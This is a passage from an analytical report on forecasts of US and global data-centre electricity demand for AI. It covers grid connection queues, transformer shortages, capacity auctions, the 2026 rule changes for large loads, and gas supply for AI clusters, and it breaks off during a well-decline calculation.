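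For the United States, the most detailed forecast comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government-funded research centre. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of servers and other machines in use by the average power of each, then adds cooling and electrical losses. The central estimate is 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. Setting every uncertain input to its lowest or highest value gives 521–843 TWh, or 9.5–15.3%. These figures replace the laboratory's December 2024 range of 6.7–12% by 2028.

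In EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low scenario includes most data centre projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high scenario includes all projects in both groups and 30% of those in early planning. In these scenarios, data centres use 380–790 TWh in 2030, or 9–17% of US electricity. The earlier *Scaling Intelligence*, by EPRI and Epoch AI, covers only AI and forecasts more than 50 GW of US AI capacity by 2030. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts that US data centres will use 728 TWh in 2030.

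Utilities and grid operators file forecasts of peak demand with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) added these up for the consultancy Grid Strategies in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* and found forecast growth of 166 GW, or 20%, between 2025 and 2030. They attribute about 90 GW of it to data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, collects forecasts of total electricity use. Smith and colleagues measure their percentages against NERC's figure for 2030, which works out to about 5,500 TWh.

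The EIA publishes a short-term outlook that ends in 2027 and a long-term one that runs to 2050. In the long-term outlook, data-centre servers use between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050, excluding cooling.

| Source | Published | Region | Scope | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asianet Newsable and Tom's Hardware, on the IEA | 2026 | World | All data centres | 240 GW and 1,000 TWh in 2030 |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | US | All data centres except cryptocurrency mining | 649 TWh in 2030 (521–843) |
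| EPRI | February 2026 | US | All data centres, including cryptocurrency mining | 380–790 TWh in 2030 |
| S&P Global | 2026 edition | US | All data centres | 728 TWh in 2030 |
| Epoch AI for EPRI | August 2025 | US | AI only | over 50 GW by 2030 |
| Wilson and colleagues | November 2025 | US | All customers | peak up 166 GW by 2030, about 90 GW of it data centres |
| NERC | 2025 edition | US | All customers | about 5,500 TWh in 2030 |
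| CNA, on the EIA | November 2026 | US | All customers | 4,370 TWh in 2027 |
| EIA, long-term | 2026 | US | Data-centre servers only | 446–818 TWh in 2050 |
| Dean | April 2025 | US | AI only | 50 GW at the end of 2027 |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | World | AI only | about 4,250 TWh around 2030 |

The percentages in these forecasts are not directly comparable because they are shares of different totals. EPRI's 17% is 790 TWh, while the 15.3% at the top of Smith and colleagues' range is 843 TWh. EPRI's numbers imply total US consumption of 4,200–4,650 TWh in 2030, far below NERC's figure. The comparisons below therefore use TWh.

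### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

A gigawatt of data-centre capacity uses 4 to 7 TWh a year, depending on how the forecaster defines capacity. The IEA's figure of 120 GW refers to installed capacity. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, 46% of what 120 GW would use at full power all year.

Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use about 50% of the grid capacity they request, because operators ask for extra to cover equipment failures and maintenance. On that assumption, 649 TWh needs 148 GW of grid connections. They warn that this is not the amount of new generation required, since the capacity of the plants needed to serve a connection can differ widely from the connection's size.

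Utilities usually plan with the load factor, which is much higher. Wilson and colleagues report that Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, found a load factor of 82% for its large data centres in 2024, and that Duke Energy plans for 80%. AI 2027's 50 GW would use 219 TWh a year at 50%, 307 TWh at 70% and 359 TWh at 82%. The comparisons below use 70%, because Dean's figure is rated power.

Forecasters also disagree about how much electricity US data centres use now. Smith and colleagues put the figure at 192 TWh in 2024 and growth in 2025 at 22%, which gives about 234 TWh for 2025. S&P Global's forecast starts from 366 TWh for the same year. The difference of 132 TWh is more than a third of the growth that S&P Global forecasts from 2025 to 2030. Cryptocurrency mining explains part of the difference, since S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026)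 includes it in a count of 64 GW of grid power for US data centres.

### Separating AI and the United States

AI uses only part of this electricity. EPRI puts its share of US data-centre use at 15–25% today. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 357 TWh in 2030, or 55% of the total. They estimate that cooling and losses add 13.6% at AI sites, which brings AI to about 405 TWh and leaves about 245 TWh for everything else. Their low and high estimates differ from the central one only in AI use, so subtracting the same 245 TWh from each gives a range of roughly 275–600 TWh for AI. Subtracting it from EPRI's range gives 135–545 TWh.

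The IEA expects AI data centres' annual electricity use to rise by about 350 TWh within four years, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. If AI's share of data-centre electricity worldwide matches EPRI's 15–25%, AI used about 70–120 TWh in 2025 and would use 420–470 TWh in 2030. If half of that is in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes, US use would be 210–235 TWh.

The table puts all of these on the same basis. The rows for Aschenbrenner and the extension of Dean's trends also rely on the assumption that half of the world's AI is in the United States.

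| Forecast of AI in the United States | Date | TWh a year | GW at a 70% load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 2030 | 210–235 | 34–38 |
| Epoch AI for EPRI | 2030 | over 307 | over 50 |
| EPRI, 2026 edition | 2030 | 135–545 | 22–89 |
| Smith and colleagues | 2030 | 405 (275–600) | 66 (45–98) |
| Dean | end of 2027 | 307 | 50 |
| Dean's trends extended | end of 2030 | 660 | 108 |
| Aschenbrenner's chips at the power real hardware needs | 2030 | 950–1,040 | 155–170 |
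| Aschenbrenner as published | 2030 | 2,125 | 243 (at full power all year) |

Smith and colleagues' row may be too high for the United States because they assume that every AI chip that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own use goes to an American site. They note that Google also sells time on such chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

### The largest gaps

Aschenbrenner's worldwide figure, 4,250 TWh for AI around 2030, differs most from the agencies' forecasts. It is more than four times what the IEA expects all data centres to use. The IEA expects total electricity use to grow from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Aschenbrenner's AI alone would take nearly four-fifths of that increase, while the IEA expects data centres to account for about a tenth.

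The gap is smaller, but remains, when the calculation uses the power that real hardware needs. At a 70% load factor, his chips would use about 1,900–2,100 TWh a year, twice the IEA's total. The 100 GW cluster alone would use 613 TWh, slightly more than the top of Smith and colleagues' range for all AI in the United States.

Dean's 50 GW is within the agencies' range for 2030, but he puts it three years earlier. The forecast by Smith and colleagues is closer to Dean's, at 464 TWh for all US data centres in 2028. Even if AI's share of that had already reached its 2030 level, AI would use about 290 TWh, slightly less than the 307 TWh a year that Dean's chips would be using in December 2027.

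The gap almost disappears if we compare capacity instead of energy. Smith and colleagues assume that inference servers run at only 20% of their maximum in 2030, because operators must buy enough for the busiest hours, and that idle servers draw 20% of their rated power. With a fifth of AI power going to training, which they assume runs at 80%, AI servers draw at most about 46% of their rated power on average. At that rate, 405 TWh in 2030 needs at least 100 GW of AI capacity, not 66 GW. If AI uses between half and five-eighths of the 464 TWh in 2028, it has 57–72 GW of capacity that year, so it would pass 50 GW around the start of 2028, close to Dean's date.

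Whether Dean is early therefore depends partly on how busy the chips are. Smith and colleagues base their low utilisation figure on what industry experts told them, and say that nobody has verifiable data. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips use 60–80% of capacity on average. Idle power is also uncertain: some experts told Smith and colleagues that it could reach half of rated power at sites that keep servers ready to answer quickly, while a hardware architect supported the 20% figure. With the same machines, raising inference utilisation and idle power to 30% each increases the 2030 total from 649 to 782 TWh.

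Dean's path conflicts more sharply with the EIA's short-term outlook. If the United States has 80% of his worldwide total throughout, its AI data centres average about 10 GW during 2025 and 37 GW during 2027. At a 70% load factor, that increase adds about 165 TWh to annual consumption. The EIA expects annual consumption by all customers to rise by 154 TWh over the same two years.

The EIA's figures are also hard to reconcile with Smith and colleagues'. Interpolating between their estimates for 2026 and 2028 gives about 375 TWh for US data centres in 2027, 140 TWh more than in 2025. Yet the EIA expects sales to the entire commercial sector, which includes most data centres, to grow by only 97 TWh, according to figures in Infobae's *Estados Unidos batirá en 2026 su tercer récord seguido* (2026). Sales figures exclude power that data centres generate for themselves, which may explain some of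 the difference. Otherwise, both forecasts can be right only if other commercial customers use less.

The EIA's long-term outlook is lower still. Smith and colleagues put the combined electricity use of AI and conventional servers at about 425 TWh in 2030, nearly as much as the 446 TWh at the bottom of the EIA's range for 2050. Utility Dive reports that the EIA's baseline assumes the laws of December 2025 stay in force, and that the agency doesn't present it as the most likely case.

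The IEA's forecast would be too low if recent growth continued for even a year. Epoch AI's data imply about 44 GW of AI capacity worldwide in late 2026, with wide uncertainty. If that doubled by the end of 2027 and ran at 60–80% of capacity, AI would use 460–620 TWh a year, which the IEA doesn't expect until about 2030 or later. The agency expects growth to slow, and says it lowered its outlook because of shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment that will persist.

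### Why utility forecasts may be too high

Developers can request power for the same data centre from several utilities before choosing a site, and each utility may add the project to its forecast. Some projects never get the money or permits they need. Others are built but use less power than their owners requested, or take several years to fill with equipment. EPRI therefore treats announced capacity as a sign of what might be coming rather than a forecast of peak demand.

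Some utilities try to correct for this. Georgia Power reduces its estimate to allow for projects that choose another supplier, never open or draw less than planned. But Wilson and colleagues found that only a few forecasts account for limits on generation and transmission. They also warn that utilities may share wrong assumptions about how many projects will be finished, in which case the errors wouldn't cancel when their forecasts are added up.

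Wilson and colleagues compared the utilities' 90 GW total with other estimates and concluded that it was about 25 GW too high. The investment bank TD Cowen used expected chip shipments to project 65 GW of new data-centre demand by 2030, and Cleanview was tracking about 60 GW of projects due before 2029. Later work by Smith and colleagues supports Wilson's conclusion. Their central forecast has US data centres using about 415 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. At an 80% load factor, 65 GW would use 456 TWh a year. The utilities' 90 GW would use 631 TWh, which exceeds even the growth from 2025 to the top of Smith's 2030 range.

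The energy forecasts look even less plausible than the peak forecasts. Utilities expect annual demand to grow by 1,394 TWh by 2030 and peak demand by 166 GW, which implies a load factor of 96% for the new demand. In Texas, ERCOT expects growth of 498 TWh in annual demand and 53 GW in peak demand, but a constant 53 GW would use only 466 TWh in a year. Growth outside the peak hours can raise the load factor above 100%, as electric heating does in New York, where demand peaks in summer. Wilson and colleagues suspect that some utilities also assume new data centres will run constantly at full power, which they call unrealistic.

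Analysts have overestimated computing's electricity use before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the estimate of current use was several times too high. Total US demand then stopped growing for more than a decade, and data centres used 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024.

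The comparison is limited because Huber and Mills started from a mistaken estimate of how much power existing equipment used, whereas today's forecasters can check their estimates against satellite images, chip sales and utility meters. Even with those sources, estimates of US use in 2025 differ by more than 50%, so today's forecasts could also start from a wrong figure.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

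Forecasts of data-centre demand have mostly gone up since 2022, though not all for the same reason.

| What the forecast covers | Earlier figure | Later figure or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US peak growth, 2022–2025, from utility filings | 18 GW | about 25 GW |
| US peak growth over the next five years, from utility filings | 24 GW (2022) | 38 GW (2023), 64 GW (2024), 166 GW (2025) |
| US data centres in 2030, EPRI | up to 9% of electricity (2024) | 9–17% (2026) |
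| US data centres in 2024, Lawrence Berkeley | a range published in December 2024 | 192 TWh, at the low end of the range |
| World data centres in 2030, IEA | 945 TWh (April 2025) | 950 TWh (April 2026), 1,000 TWh (World Energy Outlook 2026) |
| US data-centre grid power in 2025, S&P Global | a forecast from June 2025 | 64.4 GW, above the forecast |
| Texas demand growth in 2027, EIA | 14% | 6% |

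Utilities have the longest forecasting record. In 2022 they expected peak demand to rise by 18 GW by 2025, and it rose by about 25 GW. The 25 GW is the sum of each area's separate peak in the utilities' 2025 filings, not a national measurement. The jump from 64 to 166 GW was also less abrupt than it looks, because updates during the year had already raised the 2024 figure to 127 GW, according to Wilson and colleagues. Even so, the increase is very large. John Wilson, the lead author, remembers thinking that the 38 GW forecast in 2023 was "huge", according to Latitude Media (2025).

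EPRI (2024) expected data centres to use up to 9% of US generation by 2030, which Energy Central gives as 403 TWh in the higher-growth scenario. Two years later, that upper estimate is the bottom of EPRI's range. EPRI attributes the increase mainly to the number of projects that developers announced or began building over 18 months.

Forecasts based on equipment have changed much less. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports the IEA's first estimate, from April 2025, which the agency has since raised by about 6%. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that bottlenecks in energy and technology supply kept the agency's central outlook close to the 2025 path, despite rapid growth in data-centre demand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts that growth at 17%, compared with 3% for all electricity use.

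Smith and colleagues' forecast for 2028 falls in the middle of the laboratory's earlier range. The new report's higher percentages come largely from extending the forecast to 2030. Changes in its inputs partly offset each other. Market analysts cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised their revenue forecasts, because manufacturers are selling fewer, more powerful chips. Lower estimates of how heavily inference servers are used also reduced the total. The researchers assume that current trends continue and don't model shortages of grid power, so they, like Dean, forecast how much electricity the equipment would need.

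This pattern suggests caution about forecasts based on project announcements, but it doesn't prove that the equipment forecasts are right. The analysts who supply them can see actual orders only six months to two years ahead. Growth can also outpace a recent forecast, as it did in 2025, when US data centres' grid power exceeded what S&P Global had expected that June.

Some of the latest revisions have been downward. PJM's January 2026 forecast lowered expected peaks through 2032, partly because the grid operator checked data-centre requests more carefully, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). In August 2026, the EIA lowered its 2027 forecast for Texas because the state's governor had announced a pause on new data centres, according to Infobae, citing Reuters. The EIA's original forecast of 14% growth was close to the 15% a year implied by ERCOT's forecast that electricity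 use in Texas would double between 2025 and 2030.

The EIA also expects national consumption to grow much more slowly than utilities forecast, by 2.1% in 2026 and 1.5% in 2027. Wilson and colleagues' total of utility forecasts, 5,591 TWh in 2030, implies growth of 5.7% a year from 2025. If the EIA is right, reaching that total would require growth of about 7–9% a year from 2028 to 2030, with the lower figure allowing for power lost on the wires. The United States last sustained growth that fast in the 1950s and 1960s, when households were buying new appliances and air conditioners.

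## Connecting to the grid: queues, transformers and rules for large loads

Utilities base their forecasts largely on customers' requests, so a data centre can appear in a forecast years before it draws any power. In the meantime, the grid operator must study the request, the utility must strengthen its network, and manufacturers must deliver the equipment. Together, these steps often take longer than building the data centre.

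### A 1 GW request, step by step

The developer first applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines, stating the site, the power needed and the intended start date. Texas requires large customers to pay a $100,000 fee and disclose duplicate requests, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* (2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that a gigawatt of data centre costs around $50 billion, so the fee alone won't stop a speculator from applying at several sites. The requirements were stricter for Batch Zero, the first group of projects that ERCOT planned to study together. Most applicants had to show that they controlled a site, post financial security and sign a notarised statement by 24 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework That Will Provide A Pathway* (2026).

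Engineers then model the grid with the new load added, to see whether any line would overload or the voltage would become unstable. PJM takes about two years to complete these studies, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* (2026). In Texas, transmission companies used to study each project separately, and a study could be out of date by the time it was finished because other customers had applied in the meantime. ERCOT's Jeff Billo called this a "study doom loop" in KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026). ERCOT's solution is to study projects in batches. Its timetable for Batch Zero allowed about nine months from the July deadline to a decision on how much power each project could draw, and over a year to a final transmission plan.

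If the existing wires can't carry the load, the utility has to build network upgrades, such as new lines and substations that other customers will also use. This step varies most from place to place. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the whole wait for power can reach seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* from the think tank CSIS.

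The utility also has to order transformers and breakers for the site itself. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because this equipment isn't available. The utility often pays no penalty for the delay, while the customer may have posted large deposits.

The last step is energisation, when the utility switches on the supply. Large sites usually take their power in stages. Amazon, for example, has a 20-year contract for 1.2 GW at a site beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, but the site won't reach that level until 2032.

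| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Application | up to a year's wait where the operator accepts requests only in batches |
| Studies | about two years in PJM, or 9–15 months on the Texas batch timetable |
| Network upgrades | from none to several years |
| Large transformers | about 2.5 years on average, up to four |
| Energisation | in stages, sometimes over several years |

Some of these steps can overlap. If a developer applied in December 2026, needed no network upgrades, and ordered transformers only after a study of one to two years, it would get power between mid-2030 and the end of 2032. If it ordered them on the day it applied, it could get power between mid-2029 and the end of 2030. By the same arithmetic, the grid-connected part of Dean's 50 GW for December 2027 depends mostly on equipment that utilities and developers had ordered by mid-2025, about two months after he published.

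### Two queues

The term "interconnection queue" can refer either to power plants waiting for permission to send electricity into the grid, which are possible supply, or to customers waiting for permission to draw electricity from it, which are possible demand.

By CSIS's count, the Texas queue of plants in January 2025 was mostly storage (165 GW) and solar (153 GW), with only 38 GW of wind and 28 GW of gas. The total of 384 GW was about six times the 63 GW that customers were requesting at the time, but much less of that capacity could be relied on when needed. PJM counts 78% of a gas plant's maximum output towards reliability, 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. Texas doesn't use these ratings, but applying them to the gas, wind and solar plants in its queue gives only about 55 GW.

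In PJM, developers have also cancelled about 24 GW of projects since 2020 after signing connection agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The researchers attribute the cancellations to refused permits, late equipment and failed financing.

The queue of customers has grown much faster. *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (Texas Energy Report, 2026) gives the June total, and *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) gives the August total.

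| Date | Large-load requests in Texas | Multiple of the record Texas peak (91.1 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 63 GW | 0.7 |
| March 2026 | 233 GW | 2.6 |
| June 2026 | 438 GW | 4.8 |
| August 2026 | 474 GW | 5.2 |

Data centres make up about 90% of the August total, which is nearly as much as the combined average output of all the country's power plants. The new process may have encouraged applications, since developers had to qualify by July to join the first batch.

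By March 2026 only about 7.5 GW of these requests had connected, 3% of the queue at that date, and projects totalling 128 GW had not yet submitted studies for ERCOT to review. The 3% understates the share that will eventually connect, because most of the requests were too new to have been built. Measuring the completion rate would require following requests of the same age until each was built or cancelled.

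In September, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66.4 GW, in its most advanced group, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* (2026). Another 158 projects, totalling 127.9 GW, qualified for study. ERCOT excluded 373 more, totalling 302.2 GW, from the batch. The three groups add up to slightly more than the August total, so the counts don't cover exactly the same requests. Even the most advanced group would equal nearly three-quarters of the state's record peak demand.

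The Texas queue is several times larger than Dean's 50 GW for the whole country and at least four times the size of Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster. That doesn't make either scenario feasible, because a project can join the queue without a power plant, a transformer or a chip. If data centres filled the roughly 427 GW they have requested with Vera Rubin racks, at 0.49 kW per H100e, they would need about 870 million H100e. Dean expects the whole world to have 100 million at the end of 2027.

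A long queue can be a sign that power is scarce, since slow connections give developers more reason to apply in several places at once. A scenario depends instead on how many gigawatts utilities energise each year. Dean's forecast requires about 26 GW of new AI capacity in the United States during 2027, more than three times the total large load connected from the Texas queue by March 2026.

### Transformers and breakers

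Transmission lines carry electricity at very high voltage to reduce losses, and transformers lower the voltage for customers. Power plants also need transformers, called generator step-up units, to raise the voltage of their output. Circuit breakers cut the current when a fault occurs. A 1 GW campus needs several large transformers, which manufacturers generally build to order.

Before the pandemic, buyers waited 7–14 months for large transformers, according to Fayyaz (2026), *24+ Month Lead Times*. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts the average wait at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. The firm's survey for the second quarter of 2025 found waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units, according to POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*.

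Estimates from 2026 are ranges rather than survey averages, so it is hard to tell whether waits have begun to shorten. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026), from May, gives waits of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. That month, pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. In November, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reported that an order can take more than three years.

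Prices have also risen. According to Wood Mackenzie, power transformers cost 77% more than in 2019 and generator step-up units 45% more. Circuit breakers cost 47% more than in 2021. The same 2025 survey found an average wait of 44 weeks for switchgear, the assemblies of breakers and switches that protect a substation. On that evidence, the transformer usually determines the schedule. Waits may be longer than average for switchgear at the highest voltages, since Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list high-voltage breakers among the parts that delay utilities.

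Transformer manufacturers are expanding. Hitachi Energy is building a $457 million plant in South Boston, Virginia, which should be the largest in the US for big transformers when it opens by 2028. Siemens Energy expects to start production in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027. Worldwide, Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of new manufacturing capacity in 2026, where 1 GVA is roughly a gigawatt of transformer capacity. Power passes through at least three transformers on its way to a data centre: one at the power plant, one or more on the grid and one at the customer's site. If each gigawatt of new demand therefore needs about 3 GVA, the new factories could equip some 65 GW of demand a year, and utilities would want part of that capacity to replace old units.

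Wood Mackenzie estimates that US supply of power transformers fell 30% short of demand in 2025. Some equipment brokers disagree that there is a real shortage, and told POWER Magazine that the problem is how companies buy, not how much factories can make. Buyers' behaviour probably does lengthen the wait. Some developers now pay a premium for factory slots before they have chosen a site, according to pv magazine, which inflates order books much as duplicate requests inflate the grid queue. Paying a premium also lets a rich AI company get ahead of a small utility, so average waits are a better guide to Dean's worldwide total than to his leading company.

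### Whether there is enough firm power

A grid connection is of little use if the region's power plants can't meet peak demand. PJM tests this in advance with a capacity auction, paying plant owners to be available in a future year. It aims to buy enough capacity that shortages force it to cut off customers no more than once every ten years.

The July 2026 auction, for the year beginning in June 2028, fell about 6.8 GW short of that requirement, according to T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* (2026) reports that the price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day. The previous auction also fell short, by about 6.5 GW. PJM bought 134.5 GW in that auction, enough for a reserve margin of 14.4%, below its 20% target.

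At the price cap, capacity for 1 GW of demand costs about $119 million a year, which is trivial beside the $50 billion cost of the data centre. AI companies could pay far more, but few new plants can be built by 2028 at any price because turbines and transformers take years to arrive.

If demand grows as PJM expects, the shortfall means a higher risk of blackouts than PJM's standard allows. Data centres account for most of that growth, so the shortfall would shrink if some of them never opened. It would more than double if one of Dean's 10 GW companies put its whole fleet in PJM, in addition to the demand already forecast.

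PJM planned to start a special auction on 30 September to buy the missing 6.8 GW. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM put the auction on hold at the last minute after FERC objected to how PJM would divide the cost among customers. PJM said it would file a revised plan by 29 October.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that new plants add about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year nationwide, after retirements. Accredited capacity is the part of a plant's maximum output that grid operators count on when supply is tightest. They expect the annual figure to pass 20 GW by the end of the decade, and they calculate that the nation's spare capacity will run out in 2027. Dean's forecast adds 26 GW in the United States that year, more than the 15 GW of new supply, which must also serve new factories and homes. Outsiders can't check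 SemiAnalysis's paid model, but NERC similarly found that 13 of the 23 areas it assesses in North America face shortfalls within ten years.

### The rule changes of 2026

Until recently, most grid operators had few rules written for customers of this size. On 18 June 2026, FERC told six regional operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. It wanted clearer studies, protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades, rules for data centres beside power plants, services for customers who can cut their use, and joint studies of new loads and the plants that would supply them. The orders left retail prices and the choice of sites to the states, and didn't cover ERCOT, which the Texas utility commission regulates. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose its own solutions on operators that failed to act, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and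 the US Grid* (2026).

The operators replied in November, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that their proposals differ by region. New England would require customers who want firm service to bring new power supply. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, would limit what other customers pay towards a project's upgrades to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million limit would apply to a 1 GW data centre, which would pay for everything above it over as long as 40 years.

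PJM made the most sweeping proposal. It would study new plants and new loads together in a single 12-month process, replacing studies that now take about two years. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, had warned that combining the studies could make them slower. Even if the plan works, it comes too late for the AI 2027 scenario, because PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Studies from that window would finish around the end of 2028.

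Texas, by contrast, stopped approvals. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the connection process. ERCOT suspended Batch Zero and stopped energising new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. It expected the checks to take several months, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* (2026). In September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres.

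Permits resumed in mid-November, which led to reports that the whole freeze had ended. National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT's reports on the audit were due on 10 December, and the utility commission was to discuss them a week later. The pause may not have stopped every site. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene's last two buildings started up in November, possibly using approvals or generators already in place.

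Regulators also worry about how large data centres behave once connected. When the grid's voltage dips, a data centre may switch to its backup supply within seconds. If many switch together, generation suddenly exceeds demand, which can spread the disturbance. NERC's chief executive has pointed to events in Virginia and Texas where data centres amplified instability. In July FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026).

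*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the draft standards cover computing loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM's proposal would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, a response to an incident in its region on 22 July. Every gigawatt-scale site would fall under such rules, which may raise its cost but don't limit how many sites the grid can connect.

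### Connecting sooner by cutting use at the peak

A data centre that agrees to draw less power from the grid when supply is short adds little to peak demand, so it can connect before the utility has finished new plants or lines. It can reduce its draw by postponing some computing, running backup generators or using batteries.

In Texas, Batch Zero gives each project it studies two limits: a firm limit, which the site may draw at any hour, and the full amount it requested. A project that wants more than its firm limit can agree to cut back when ERCOT instructs it to. In an example from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, a 150 MW site drops to 100 MW when a line is overloaded. A project can also build its own generation and cap what it takes from the grid, so a 1,000 MW site might never draw more than 100 MW from the grid.

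FERC has approved a service in SPP that gives large loads an interruptible supply for up to seven years while the utility builds the infrastructure needed for a firm supply. SPP has also proposed a service for places that need no grid upgrades, which would cut customers to zero whenever the local price passed $25 per megawatt-hour. Other regions propose much higher price triggers, so a data centre on this service would probably be cut off for many more hours than under those proposals.

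PJM's version is stricter about speed and would require customers to reduce their use within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend a customer for 120 days after one failure and end the service after a second.

A data centre with no other source of power would lose much less money by switching off occasionally than by waiting for a connection. If a $50 billion site lasts five years, each idle hour wastes about $1.1 million. Fifty idle hours a year would waste $57 million and 0.6% of the site's computing. A company that has already bought the chips and buildings would lose about $10 billion by waiting a year for power.

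Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think flexible loads could easily free tens of gigawatts, but they doubt this will happen soon because contracts and regulations change slowly. Average US demand is more than 260 GW below the peak, but most of that gap isn't available. Plants need maintenance, some of them burn expensive fuel, and local lines can be full even when the country as a whole has power to spare. The first few gigawatts of flexible load may have to stop for only a handful of hours, but as more data centres join, they fill the next-busiest hours too, and all of them have to cut back more often.

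A flexible site still needs a transformer and breakers. ERCOT stresses that capping grid use lets a site use more power sooner within the limits of the existing lines, but doesn't make the connection itself faster. Lack of backup power is another obstacle. Meta runs many of its AI data centres without generators, which makes them cheaper, but a site without generators or batteries can cut its use only by stopping chips.

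Some new data centres may have to accept power cuts during shortages. In August PJM asked FERC to let it cut power to new loads of 50 MW or more before other customers, unless those loads secured their own supply by June 2027. PJM can't switch off individual sites itself, so it would depend on utilities and state governments to carry out the cuts.

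## Gas supply and gas turbines

Data centres that must supply their own power usually use natural gas. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner bases his case for the 100 GW cluster on gas, arguing that the United States has plenty of it and that the barriers are "entirely self-made", meaning climate pledges, slow permits and rigid utility regulation.

His calculation starts with the Marcellus and Utica shales, the gas-bearing rock around Pennsylvania. They produced about 36 billion cubic feet (bcf) a day when he wrote, enough for just under 150 GW of continuous power from simple generators or 250 GW from combined-cycle plants. He estimates that the cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, each producing 0.01 bcf a day. One rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs could drill them all in ten months, and after that a single rig could replace the wells as they ran down. The power plants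 would cost under $1,000 per kilowatt (kW), or about $100 billion for 100 GW, and take about two years to build.

### How many wells

Together, 1,200 wells would produce 12 bcf a day. The power this gas can generate depends on the plant, and Aschenbrenner uses three conversion rates in different parts of the argument.

| Conversion rate in the essay | GW per bcf a day | Power from 1,200 wells | Wells needed for 100 GW |
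|---|---|---|---|
| Simple generators | 4.2 | 50 GW | 2,400 |
| 0.13 kWh per cubic foot | 5.4 | 65 GW | 1,850 |
| Combined-cycle plants | 6.9 | 83 GW | 1,440 |

Even with combined-cycle plants, the wells would supply too little gas for 100 GW, leaving a shortfall of 17 GW. To generate 100 GW from 12 bcf a day, the plants would have to turn about 66% of the gas's heat into electricity, which no existing plant achieves. The essay's 250 GW figure implies an efficiency of about 55%, at which 40 rigs would need 12 months to drill enough wells.

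The essay's estimate of the drilling needed afterwards is further off. Aschenbrenner assumes that each well yields about 20 bcf over its life. At 12 bcf a day, the cluster would burn 365 bcf a month, so drillers would need six rigs to add the 18 wells a month that replace the gas. The essay's figure of two wells a month would be about right for a 10 GW cluster.

A well's output also falls from the day it opens, and fastest at the start. At a constant 0.01 bcf a day, a well would use up its 20 bcf in five and a half years, but shale wells produce for decades at a shrinking rate. Engineers often describe the decline with a curve like this one:

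output after t years = 0.01 bcf a day ÷ (1 + 0.51 × t)

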